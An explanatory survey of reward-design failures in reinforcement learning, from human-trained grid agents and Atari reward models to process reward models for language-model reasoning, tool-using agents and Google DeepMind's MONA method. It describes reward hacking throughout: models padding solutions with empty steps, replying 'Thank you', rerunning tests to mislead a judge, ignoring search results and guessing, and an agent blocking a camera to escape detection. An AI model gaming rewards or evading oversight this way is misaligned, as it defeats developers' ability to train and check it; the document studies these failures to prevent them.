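An agent with γ = 0 avoids the trap because it never adds rewards up. It uses reward only to rank the actions in one state, and trainers seem to use the keys in roughly that way. Knox and Stone therefore endorsed myopic learning for episodic tasks with a goal. They also noticed that earlier researchers had moved toward it without commenting on it, mostly using discount factors between 0 and 0.9. One system used 0.99, but it took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only about 13% of its full value.

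A myopic agent, which considers only immediate reward, learns which action to take in each place but nothing about the goal, so the trainer has to teach every move.

### Sending the agent back to the start

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried to keep the long horizon by making the task *continuing*. When the agent reaches the goal, it goes back to the start, and the rewards it earns afterwards still count towards its return.

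In the corridor, returning the agent to the start when it reaches the goal can remove the exploit. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each forward step and no other reward. At γ = 0.99, walking the two steps to the goal is worth 1.99 if the task ends there, while stepping back and forth forever is worth 50.25. If arrival instead returns the agent to the start, walking straight earns 1 at every step and is worth 100, more than the loop. It also no longer matters how generous the trainer is overall, because adding a constant to every reward can't change the best policy in a task that never ends.

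With this change, 19 of 23 trainers succeeded fully at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone describe this as the first known case of successful far-sighted learning from live human reward. The agents also seemed to have learned something about the goal itself. Of the 19 successful agents, 18 could reach it from all ten off-route cells that Knox and Stone tried. When the usual route was blocked, 9 of the 19 found another way to the goal. Only 1 of 14 successful agents trained at γ = 0.9 found another way, and none trained at a lower γ did.

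Uneven praise can keep an agent from finishing a route even when arriving no longer cuts off its rewards. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for each correct step on the 19-step route, except for +3 at one awkward corner, and 0 for stepping back. The full route earns 21 points in 19 steps, or about 1.1 a step. Going back and forth across the corner earns 3 points every two steps, or 1.5 a step, so a far-sighted agent will keep doing that.

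In the experiments, the remedy failed for a different reason. Few real tasks are small enough for an agent to recalculate the value of every state between steps, so Knox and Stone tried a planner that simulates 40-step paths from the agent's current position and therefore updates mostly nearby states. With this planner, the median time to first reach the goal in the continuing task at γ = 0.99 rose from 70 steps to 250.

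Knox and Stone suspect that the trainers' generosity is again the reason the agent stays where it is. All value estimates start at zero, and because most rewards are positive, each update tends to raise the estimate for a nearby cell above the estimates for cells the planner has not yet considered. The trainer can't draw the agent away by praising steps close to the goal, because the agent never takes any. Higher starting estimates would make the agent explore, but it would then spend a long time doing things its trainer had discouraged. Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for current applications and leave far-sighted learning in large worlds as a research problem.

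### Praise as a message

Psychologists have suggested why trainers reward in this way. In 2015, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked whether people who teach with rewards and punishments are reinforcing behaviour or communicating. According to the title of a 2019 follow-up, people use them "as communication, not reinforcements".

Marklund and colleagues summarise the 2015 study as finding that people often gave feedback that reflected how good an action was compared with the best one available. Ho and colleagues then showed that if a program treats this feedback as step reward, the resulting reward function can give the agent an incentive to remain in states that have no true reward.

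A driving instructor who says "good" when a learner steers back into the lane is commenting on the correction. The learner gains nothing by drifting out and steering back to hear it again, but a program that adds up the comments would, unless the instructor criticized drifting at least as strongly. On this account, feedback that is accurate every time can still produce a positive circuit, because the trainer is judging individual actions and the algorithm is adding up the judgments. Asking trainers to be more careful would do little to prevent this.

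### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

A person can also teach an agent by comparing short clips of behaviour. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. The agents began by imitating recordings of an expert player. A neural network then learned a reward function from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds, and the agents trained on that reward. In most runs, a program replaced the human annotator and chose the clip that earned more game reward, so that the researchers could check the learned reward against the true one.

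The method beat pure imitation in most of the games and reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro. In those runs, labelling continued during training. Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, these agents did much worse than the original ones, even though a finished reward model ought to make the task easier. The new agents' predicted reward rose steeply while their game scores collapsed.

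Marklund and colleagues describe two of the failures in this study. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward function rewards being at the top of the ladder, so the agent stays on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, a suspect is hiding behind a window. The agent walks left and right below it, collecting predicted reward, instead of jumping up to catch him.

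Marklund and colleagues attribute the ladder case to conflating reward with value, since the top rung is good only as a step towards the key. That describes the learned reward well, but the mistake need not have come from a person. Ibarz and colleagues picked the best of several runs and had only one run of each game with human annotators, so the frozen models seem to come from runs with the simulated annotator. It judged each clip only by the game reward in it.

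At least two features of the method could have produced the same result. First, each label applies to a whole clip, so it is hard for the network to learn which frame earned the points. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned reward matched the true one better over long stretches than over short ones, and that agents could exploit the poor timing. Second, in some runs the program automatically labeled the expert's clips as better than the barely trained agent's, which would credit the expert's climbing whether or not it scored.

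Third, comparisons contain little information about size. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. A learned reward can therefore understate how much better the key is than the ladder. These agents used γ = 0.99, at which repeating a ten-step lap beats finishing if each lap earns at least 9.6% of the finishing return. The learned reward for a lap can cross that threshold even when the true reward is far below it.

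The ladder case also bears on Knox and Stone's remedy. Ibarz and colleagues hid lost lives and the ends of games from their agents, so play was one long episode for each agent. The agent on the ladder stalled even though rewards after a restart still counted. Presumably the top rung, like the corner with the extra praise, gave more predicted reward per step than the rest of the game.

Human annotators also introduced errors. They were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, told to judge only the outcome visible in a clip, but they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the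 ball and collecting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, although deaths do not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and concluded that keeping a person in the loop prevents it in these games. Once an exploit becomes common, it appears in the clips, the annotator marks it down and the network learns from the correction. This is good evidence that continued labelling guards against errors the annotator can recognise. It did not correct the easy hits in Pong, because the annotators preferred those clips. Correction also takes time. Human annotators labelled new clips about every six hours, and the agent took about 1.2 million steps between rounds.

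### Advantage mistaken for reward

Methods that learn from people's comparisons of clips usually assume that people prefer the clip with more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume instead that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning the one in which the agent's decisions lose less reward compared with the best decisions. In their example, every step gives a reward of −1 and both clips last two steps, so each has a total reward of −2. In one clip the agent follows the best route, and in the other its moves leave it 4 points worse off than it could have been. Under the usual assumption, people would have no preference, but nearly everyone would choose the first clip.

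Regret is the sum of *optimal advantages* with the sign reversed. The optimal advantage of an action is

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

where Q\* and V\* are the values under the best policy. It is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. If people judge by regret, then a program that believes it is learning reward is really learning an estimate of A\*.

With the exact A\*, this mistake is harmless. In the corridor with Knox's repaired reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the best policy has a value of −2 in the starting cell and −1 in the middle cell. A forward step has an advantage of 0. Stepping back from the middle has an advantage of −1 − 2 + 1 = −2, so every lap loses 2 points and no loop is worth repeating. Knox and colleagues prove that using A\* as the reward keeps the same set of optimal policies for any discount factor. The result is the same as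 potential-based shaping with V\* as the potential.

A learned estimate lacks this protection because comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine its overall level. Adding a constant to every step's score raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so the predicted choice doesn't change. The next table shows four versions of the corridor's advantage that fit the same comparisons equally well.

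| Constant added to every step | Forward step | Step back from the middle | One lap | Going straight to the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 3 |

Adding 1.5 to the reward makes each lap earn a point, so an agent that doesn't discount future rewards never finishes. If the added constant is negative, the agent gains by ending the episode sooner. This does no harm in the corridor, where the episode ends only at the goal, but the same incentive made the car crash to escape its −1 per step.

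Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds. They trained 1,080 estimates of the advantage on simulated preferences and used each estimate for two agents. One agent took the highest-scoring action in each state, and the other treated the scores as rewards and maximised their sum. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the return of the most rewarding loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. If that return was positive, the agent that summed the scores avoided ending the episode, and if it was negative, the agent tried to end it. Nobody has worked out what determines the sign, so a designer can't count on it being right.

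The simplest fix is to take the highest-scoring action at each step, which amounts to setting γ = 0. Another is to extend clips past the end of an episode, with zero reward for every step after it. This gives the program a fixed point of reference and pulls the best score in each state towards zero, though not all the way. A designer could also subtract the best score in each state by hand. Doing so removed every difference between the two agents in the 90 grid worlds, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because it can change the best policy if people turn out to judge by reward.

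Their analysis may also explain why a common way of training chatbots has worked. Developers learn a score for each reply from human comparisons, then train the model to maximise the score of its next reply, as if γ were 0. This has no obvious justification if the score is a reward, because it ignores the rest of the conversation, but it is the right way to use an estimated advantage. If a developer later trained a model on the sum of these scores over a whole conversation, and ordinary replies had positive scores, the model could increase its total by prolonging the conversation.

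All the preferences in these experiments came from a program that judged by regret, so the experiments show what follows if people judge the same way. The evidence that people do comes from earlier work by Knox and others, who found that regret predicts human choices better than the reward in a clip does.

This only appears to conflict with Marklund and colleagues' theorem that the usual method learns the value function, which can make the worst policy optimal when used as the reward. The two accounts of human judgement are very close, and they predict identical choices when both clips start in the same state and chance plays no part. They differ in what the learned reward function takes as input. Marklund and colleagues' function scores states, so it can only score the instrumental goal as a good place to be, and an agent can then collect that reward by staying there. Knox and colleagues'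 function scores an action in a state, so it can give a high score for moving to the instrumental goal and a low one for staying there.

The reward model of Ibarz and colleagues took only screen images as input. They left out the agent's actions because including them had not improved performance. Leaving them out may have done more harm than good, since without actions as input, a network is less able to distinguish reaching the top of a ladder from sitting there.

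### Rewards that engineers write

Engineers who write reward functions in code can consider whole trips rather than single steps, but they often don't. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple sanity checks and applied them to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. They report near-universal flaws and suspect that reward functions for other tasks may be just as bad. Researchers in the field wrote these functions, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the flaws.

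Driving is admittedly a hard case. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward for driving has to combine several conflicting objectives, and that the task depends on region, weather and road type. It also concludes that current work puts too little emphasis on designing the reward function. Neither publication gives a failure rate for the reward code that language models now write.

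A reviewer can find some flaws in a reward function without training an agent, by scoring whole trips and checking whether a person would rank them in the same order. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 10 metres of progress, loses 0.1 points every second, and loses 20 points for a crash, which ends the episode. None of these numbers looks odd. The destination is 1,000 metres away, and there is a slow lorry in front of the car.

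| Trip | Return without discounting |
| --- | --- |
| Overtake and arrive after 80 seconds | 100 − 8 = 92 |
| Stay behind the lorry and arrive after 100 seconds | 100 − 10 = 90 |
| Overtake and crash halfway, after 40 seconds | 50 − 4 − 20 = 26 |
| Stay parked until a time limit of 200 seconds | −20 |

This reward function scores the crash 46 points higher than staying parked, though most people would rank the crash last. The crash penalty is the largest single number in the function, but the car collects 50 points for progress before it crashes.

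A second check turns the same returns into a level of risk. Let G be the return if a gamble succeeds, L the return if it fails and S the return of the safe alternative. The gamble and the safe choice have equal expected returns when the chance of failure is

p = (G − S)/(G − L)

For overtaking, this is (92 − 90)/(92 − 26), or 3%. An agent that maximises this reward will overtake whenever it expects to crash less than once in 33 attempts. No reasonable driver would accept that risk to save 20 seconds, and a reviewer can find the problem with one line of arithmetic. To lower the threshold to one crash in ten million attempts, the designer would need a crash penalty of about 20 million points. But if the agent crashes often while learning, a penalty that large may teach it to stay parked.

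Both calculations should use the same discount factor as training, since discounting can reverse which of two trips scores higher. They cover only the trips that somebody thinks of. A reviewer of CoastRunners would probably have compared fast races with slow ones and not considered circling in the lagoon. In a small environment, a program can search for profitable loops instead, as Knox and Stone did with their 42 reward models. In a large one, the designer has to train agents and see what they do.

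Training a single agent is a weak test of a reward function. Knox and Stone ran a version of the grid task in which a pit was closer to the start than the goal was. In the episodic version at γ = 0.99, significantly more trainers got their agent to the goal ten times when it used the weaker planner, which updates mostly nearby states, than when it planned almost perfectly. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits. An engineer who tested only that planner would have overrated the rewards, much as a faulty proxy looked sound when Pan and colleagues tested it with small traffic agents.

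Each of the nine frozen Atari reward models had already helped to produce a successful agent, but three failed badly with a second agent that used the same learning algorithm. Good behaviour from one training run therefore doesn't show that the final reward function is safe to reuse.

A poor result can be just as misleading, because it may come from the learning algorithm rather than the reward function. Ibarz and colleagues compared their agents trained without demonstrations with agents from an earlier study, which used a similar number of comparisons but a different algorithm. Their agent scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the earlier one scored 0, but 5,800 in Q\*bert, where the earlier one scored 13,000. A designer who sees a low score should therefore also check the proxy return, as with the jumping agent in the corridor, before blaming the reward function.

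## Language models trained on scores for each reasoning step

The simplest reward for a language model that solves maths problems is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Every step before the final answer gets a reward of 0, and γ is usually 1 because an answer has a finite length, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). This *outcome reward* gives little guidance, because if a twenty-line solution goes wrong in line 3, all twenty lines get the same blame.

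Developers can get more detailed feedback from a *process reward model*, a second language model that reads the solution so far and scores its latest step, usually a line or a paragraph. Training this model requires labelled steps. Labelling them by hand is expensive, so developers often use a program that has a language model complete a partial solution several times and checks how often the final answer is right. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that a label can mean either that the step is correct or that it has high value, meaning a good chance of leading to the right answer.

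The usual way to train on these scores is to add them up:

return = outcome reward + α × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)

Here r_k is the score of step k, K is the number of steps and α sets the weight of the scores. If a solution has three sound steps that score 0.9 each, its step scores total 2.7. Ten empty steps that score 0.6 each total 6, even though each one scores lower than any of the sound steps. A model that has solved the problem can also gain by padding its solution, since each extra step with a positive score raises the return.

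If each step's score estimates the chance of success, adding up the scores treats value as reward, which is the mistake Marklund and colleagues analysed. A promising half-finished solution is then like their instrumental goal, because the model can stay there and keep collecting high scores by writing lines that change nothing.

### Padding and two rules against it

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their program labelled a step correct if any of eight completions reached the right answer. An empty line after a sound start would usually pass, because it doesn't stop the completions from succeeding.

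Training on the outcome reward alone raised accuracy from 24.9% to 30.6%. When Gao and colleagues added the summed step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data and kept falling. The solutions grew longer and filled up with short steps, some just a single word or an emoji. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula" without doing any of these things, and these steps scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Later steps such as "ready" and "nothing" scored only about 0.12, but they still added to the return, which reached 146. In these experiments, step scores had a weight of 1 and a correct answer had a weight of 5, so a correct ten-step solution could earn at most 15.

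Gao and colleagues proposed two rules. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

new reward for step k = min(r_k − η, 0)

No step can now earn a positive reward, so padding can't raise the return. With η = 0.8, the three sound steps earn 0 and the ten empty ones lose 2 points in total. But an empty step that scores above the threshold, as "Understand pattern" would, loses no points.

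*Delta* subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

new reward for step k = r_k − r_{k+1}

The second-to-last step keeps its own score, and the last step gets 0 because the outcome reward already covers it. The step rewards from step k onwards telescope to r_k, which is at most 1. In effect, Delta trains each step on its own score and the final outcome, and later scores don't affect it. Unlike potential-based shaping, Delta can still change which solution is best, because the term left after cancellation depends on the step the model has just written.

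Two better-known remedies did worse on solutions that Gao and colleagues had deliberately padded. Dividing the total score by the number of steps still favoured some repetition, because repeating a final sentence that scores above average raises the average. A penalty for each step also let some kinds of padding raise the score.

Accuracy was 30.6% with the outcome reward alone, 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. Across six models, results on MATH with both rules ranged from 0.4 points worse than the outcome reward to 0.9 points better. When the models sampled their words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one, the gain was between 0.4 and 1.8 points. The rules clearly prevented the damage, but once they were in place, the step scores added little. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists both rules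 as remedies for repetition and padding.

### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

A chain of reasoning is usually only as good as its worst step. When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they commonly rank each solution by its lowest score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that training should do the same. If step w has the lowest score, the return from step t is

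G_t = min(r_t, …, r_K) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Steps up to the weakest one share its score, and later steps get nothing. To use this in ordinary training code, Cheng and colleagues replace each score by

r_k × e^(−r_k/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−r_K/T))

and add up the results as usual. A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value they used, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.001, 0.199 and 0.002, which add up to 0.202.

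The table compares the four rules on invented solutions, before any outcome reward.

| Solution | Sum | Clip, η = 0.8 | Delta | Weakest step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three sound steps at 0.9 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ten empty steps at 0.6 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Three sound steps, then ten empty ones | 8.7 | −2.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A single "Thank you", scored 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

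Delta neither rewards nor punishes padding after a sound start, while the weakest-step rule punishes it. But the weakest-step rule ranks the "Thank you" first, which turned out to matter.

Cheng and colleagues show how the sum can reward the wrong steps in a real example with nine steps. The first three discuss how to solve the problem, and the other six attempt it and make mistakes. Under summation, the first three steps received credit of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the other six received negative credit. Training would therefore teach the model to discuss problems rather than solve them. Under the weakest-step rule, all nine steps received negative credit, and the first incorrect step received the largest penalty.

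In full training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summation collapsed after 25 updates, even when the model also received outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems. By update 80, the model's average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. Runs with the weakest-step rule stayed stable for at least 200 updates. The next table gives their average scores. The last column shows results with step scores for every problem and outcome rewards for one in ten.

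| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward only | Weakest-step scores only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores also made learning faster. On one benchmark, training with them matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about 30% as many updates.

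The comparison is less decisive than it looks because most of the combined method's lead in the middle row comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the other two methods scored 60.0. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, the three methods are within a point of each other. The scores also come from the best checkpoint each run saved, so they don't reflect any later collapse.

Every run that Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone eventually failed in the same way. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run, the failure began at update 270, when the step-based reward rose and the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. This type of process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for an opening pleasantry can't depend on whether a solution follows. Outcome rewards on 10% of the problems prevented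 the failure, presumably because a pleasantry never contains the right answer.

A different way of calculating the average against which training compares each solution led to another exploit, because it penalised solutions with more steps. Blank lines separated the steps, so the model stopped writing blank lines, and its whole solution counted as a single step. Training can change what counts as a step when the model's own formatting defines the steps.

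Outcome rewards can fail too. In a run that combined both rewards but doubled the step scores, the answer checker began to accept some long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the outcome reward from these solutions, but the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which their repetition test missed.

### Rewarding progress

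All these rules start from a score for how good a step looks. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards the *change* in the chance of reaching the right answer. If the chance is 60% both before and after an empty step, the step earns 0 instead of 0.6. If three useful steps raise the chance from 60% to 75%, 90% and then 100%, they earn 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10.

The two approaches can rank steps in opposite orders. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 55% to 50%, and another, in a less promising solution, raises it from 15% to 35%. A reward for the current chance of success favours the first step, even though only the second made success more likely. Setlur and colleagues want to encourage steps like the second because they may lead to a new approach to a hard problem. They don't require each step to look mathematically relevant, since a model may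 sometimes need trivial or repetitive steps to find the answer.

An extra reward based on the model's own chance of success would add nothing new, because standard training already estimates which steps improve that chance. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure the chance of success of a second policy, the *prover*, which finishes the solutions. A very strong prover succeeds after almost any step and a very weak one almost always fails, so neither is much use for judging a step.

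One kind of prover takes K attempts from the original model and keeps the best. If the model succeeds with probability p and the prover can recognise a correct answer, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises p from 10% to 20%. The measured progress, which is the increase in the prover's chance of success, is 0.10 with one attempt, 0.25 with four and only 0.03 with 32. A moderately strong prover therefore gives the clearest signal here.

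Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They report that progress rewards made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient as outcome reward models and raised accuracy by more than 6%. Earlier automated step scores had improved on outcome models by only 1 to 2%. Adding unnecessary steps also earns nothing if the estimates of progress are accurate, because the changes in the estimated chance of success add up to the last estimate minus the first. But a learned estimate can be wrong, so a model could earn reward for a step that only appears to make success more likely.

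### Agents that use tools over many turns

The same choice arises when a language model works as an agent. In each *turn*, the model runs a command or calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Developers can reward each turn separately, which may speed up learning, but *RSPO* (2026) warns that these rewards can conflict with the outcome reward.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested rewards for each turn on film-trailer editing. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 tasks of four types, such as choosing shots, putting them in order and adding sound and transitions. The language model Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every turn, and automatic checks and a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the finished work. One version of training gave the turn scores a fixed weight for all 50 updates. Another kept that weight until update 20, then reduced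 it to zero by update 30.

At first, the turn scores helped the agent learn to use its tools and look at the footage. But when the weight on these scores stayed fixed, the agent increasingly reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. Its turn scores kept rising while it finished fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell. It ended with lower scores than an agent trained only on outcomes on three of the four task types. Gradually phasing out the turn scores avoided most of this and gave an overall score of 0.447, compared with 0.413 for outcome-only training and 0.284 before training.

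In this method, a turn's credit depends on the outcome and on how its own score compares with that of the same turn in other attempts, but not on the scores of later turns. A redundant tool call can still be rewarded if the judge scores it well, so summation can't be the whole explanation here. Removing the incentive to accumulate steps therefore doesn't correct a judge that is wrong about a single step.

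Nearly all the benefit of fading came from the longest tasks, in which the agent added sound and transitions. These took more than 60 turns on average after outcome-only training, and fading raised their score from 0.201 to 0.293. On the other three types, the largest gain was 0.052. But the long tasks were the only ones that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored entirely by judgement, without automatic checks, so some of the gain might reflect preferences that the two Gemini models share. The test set also had only 26 of these tasks.

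*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar exploit in agents that run commands. One of its rewards is for repeatedly trying to fix a problem and testing the result, as judged by a language model. An agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. The paper proposes programmed checks for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar tricks, with a reward of −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. As with Clip, the agent can't accumulate reward from these checks. The paper says that they largely prevent the most common exploits, but they wouldn't penalize a trick that isn't on the list.

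Training over whole conversations doesn't remove the problem either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a chatbot in multi-turn conversations with simulated users. Its performance on a separate evaluation improved and then declined, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The chatbot learned habits such as asking several questions at once, and the same habits appeared when it was trained on single replies.

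### The case for outcome rewards alone

Given these failures, a developer might prefer to reward only the result. In maths or programming, a program can check the answer with little computation, and padding earns no reward unless it helps produce a correct answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are often better for choosing among finished solutions, but that outcome rewards can work better in reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 listed process reward models among the methods they tried without success. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with an outcome reward contains an implicit process reward, because it compares several attempts at the same task.

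Training on outcomes alone makes *credit assignment*, or telling which step led to the result, harder. Suppose that including a certain step raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. Detecting this from outcomes alone requires about 200 attempts with the step and 200 without it before the expected difference is twice its standard error. If the step raises the chance only to 51%, about 20,000 of each are needed. Cheng and colleagues' training runs compared eight solutions per problem. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that the difficulty grows with the number of turns, which fits the small gain from outcome-only training on Zhao and colleagues' longest tasks.

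*AgenticRag-R1* (2026) gives a theorem about the same weakness. If an attempt succeeds despite a wrong step, an outcome reward credits that step as much as the steps that led to the answer, so the update from that attempt makes the mistake more likely. Over many attempts, however, a harmful step should appear more often in failures than in successes, so training should eventually discourage it. The theorem shows why learning can be slow and noisy, but it doesn't show that outcome rewards favour mistakes in the long run.

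Some methods divide credit among steps without a separate step scorer. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the agent's own language model the successful result and measure the probability it then assigns to each action. Actions with a higher probability than the average for that attempt get extra credit. The method multiplies the ratio of an action's probability to that average by the outcome reward, so padding in an attempt that earns no outcome reward gets no hindsight credit. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the method had a success rate of 73.8% on WebShop, an online shopping task, compared with 66.1% for plain GRPO. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, its success rate was 91.4%, compared with 77.6% for plain GRPO.

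The ratio is an imperfect measure of an action's usefulness. In theory, it should compare how likely the action is with and without knowledge of the result, but the practical version compares the action's likelihood with that of the other actions in the same attempt. A routine action that is easy to predict even without knowing the result could therefore receive extra credit.

Adding other rewards to the outcome reward can undermine it, as Li and colleagues showed with correctness and brevity. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave equal weight to correctness, format and length and saw a similar collapse into short wrong answers, with accuracy falling from 26% to 9% within five updates. Their remedy gives more weight to whichever reward is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. On three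 maths benchmarks, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters averaged 56% accuracy before training, 38% after training with fixed weights and 61% after training with adjusted weights.

Even a reliable check of the final answer doesn't constrain how the agent reaches it. Wang and colleagues describe agents that call a search tool because the procedure requires it, then ignore the results and guess. If the guess is right, it earns the same outcome reward as real research. They recommend verifying individual tool calls, but a developer who rewards calls that pass verification is again rewarding steps, and has to make sure that the agent can't earn more just by making more calls.

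## Training on single steps with an overseer's forecast

Myopic training removes the incentive for exploits that depend on adding up step scores. Knox and Stone had already recommended it for agents that learn from human reward. But a myopic agent doesn't learn to prepare for the future unless the reward for each step takes the future into account.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method that trains each action only on its immediate reward and on *approval*, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be.

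### Two sources of foresight

In each state s, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + γ × expected value of the next state

MONA keeps the immediate reward and replaces the second term:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Ordinary training estimates value from the rewards that agents collected, so an early action gets credit for whatever came later, including reward from an exploit that nobody noticed. Under approval, an action gets credit only for the benefits that the overseer expects. An overseer who can't see the point of a strange preparatory move will give it little approval, even without realizing that it is part of an exploit.

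Approval can come from a person, a hand-written rule, a trained model or a research team that spends months on the question. The agent may also explain its action first, although this gives it more opportunity to mislead the overseer. The only firm restriction is that approval must not depend on what the action turns out to cause. The code change is small. The trainer cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds approval to the rewards and runs the usual update.

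Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about approval that equals the expected future reward under some policy. If that policy is optimal, the MONA agent is optimal too, and if it belongs to an imperfect expert, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results are about performance on the environment's own reward, which may be the faulty one.

Suppose that in the corridor, with γ = 0.99, the overseer forecasts how many points an agent would earn from each cell by walking straight to the goal. In the middle cell, stepping back then earns an approval of 11.77, while finishing earns 11. The agent therefore circles forever, even though it is myopic and the overseer's forecast assumed a straight walk. The theorem still holds, because circling does earn more points.

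If the overseer instead forecasts only what the designer wants, which is an arrival worth 10, stepping back earns only 0.99 × 9.9 = 9.80, so the agent finishes. Approval therefore has to be a forecast of usefulness, because a forecast of proxy reward can bring the exploit back.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state their main theoretical claim using a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent has a *control incentive* on a variable if it could score higher by setting that variable directly. For a single decision, the agent has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to something that training maximises.

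In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, that state affects the one after it, and each state affects a reward that counts towards the return. The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for the current action count, so the agent has a control incentive on those two and on the state the action directly produces, but not on any later state or reward.

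The proof consists only of following the arrows in the diagram, so its conclusion is only as reliable as the diagram. The agent still has an incentive to influence approval, for instance by making a human rater expect a good result. The proof also covers only what training rewards, which may not match what the trained network does.

### A camera, two boxes and a hole

The simplest of Farquhar and colleagues' three test cases, Camera Dropbox, adapts a toy problem that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015. An agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera at the other end of the bottom row ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent receives +1 for each box it pushes into the hole and -0.01 for each move, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves.

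If the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, the box blocks its view of the hole, and the agent can then push both boxes into the hole. The numbers of moves in the table are invented but plausible. The intended reward is +1 for the first box and −1 for any other.

| Plan | Moves | Return the agent receives | Return under the intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push in one box | 8 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
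| Block the camera, then push in both boxes | 20 | 1.80 | −0.20 |

Blocking the camera carries the same 0.01 penalty as any other move, so a reviewer who reads the step rewards will find nothing odd about it. But it raises the attainable return from about 1 to about 2. Even if the agent used all 50 moves for the exploit, its return would be 1.50, more than it could get without blocking the camera.

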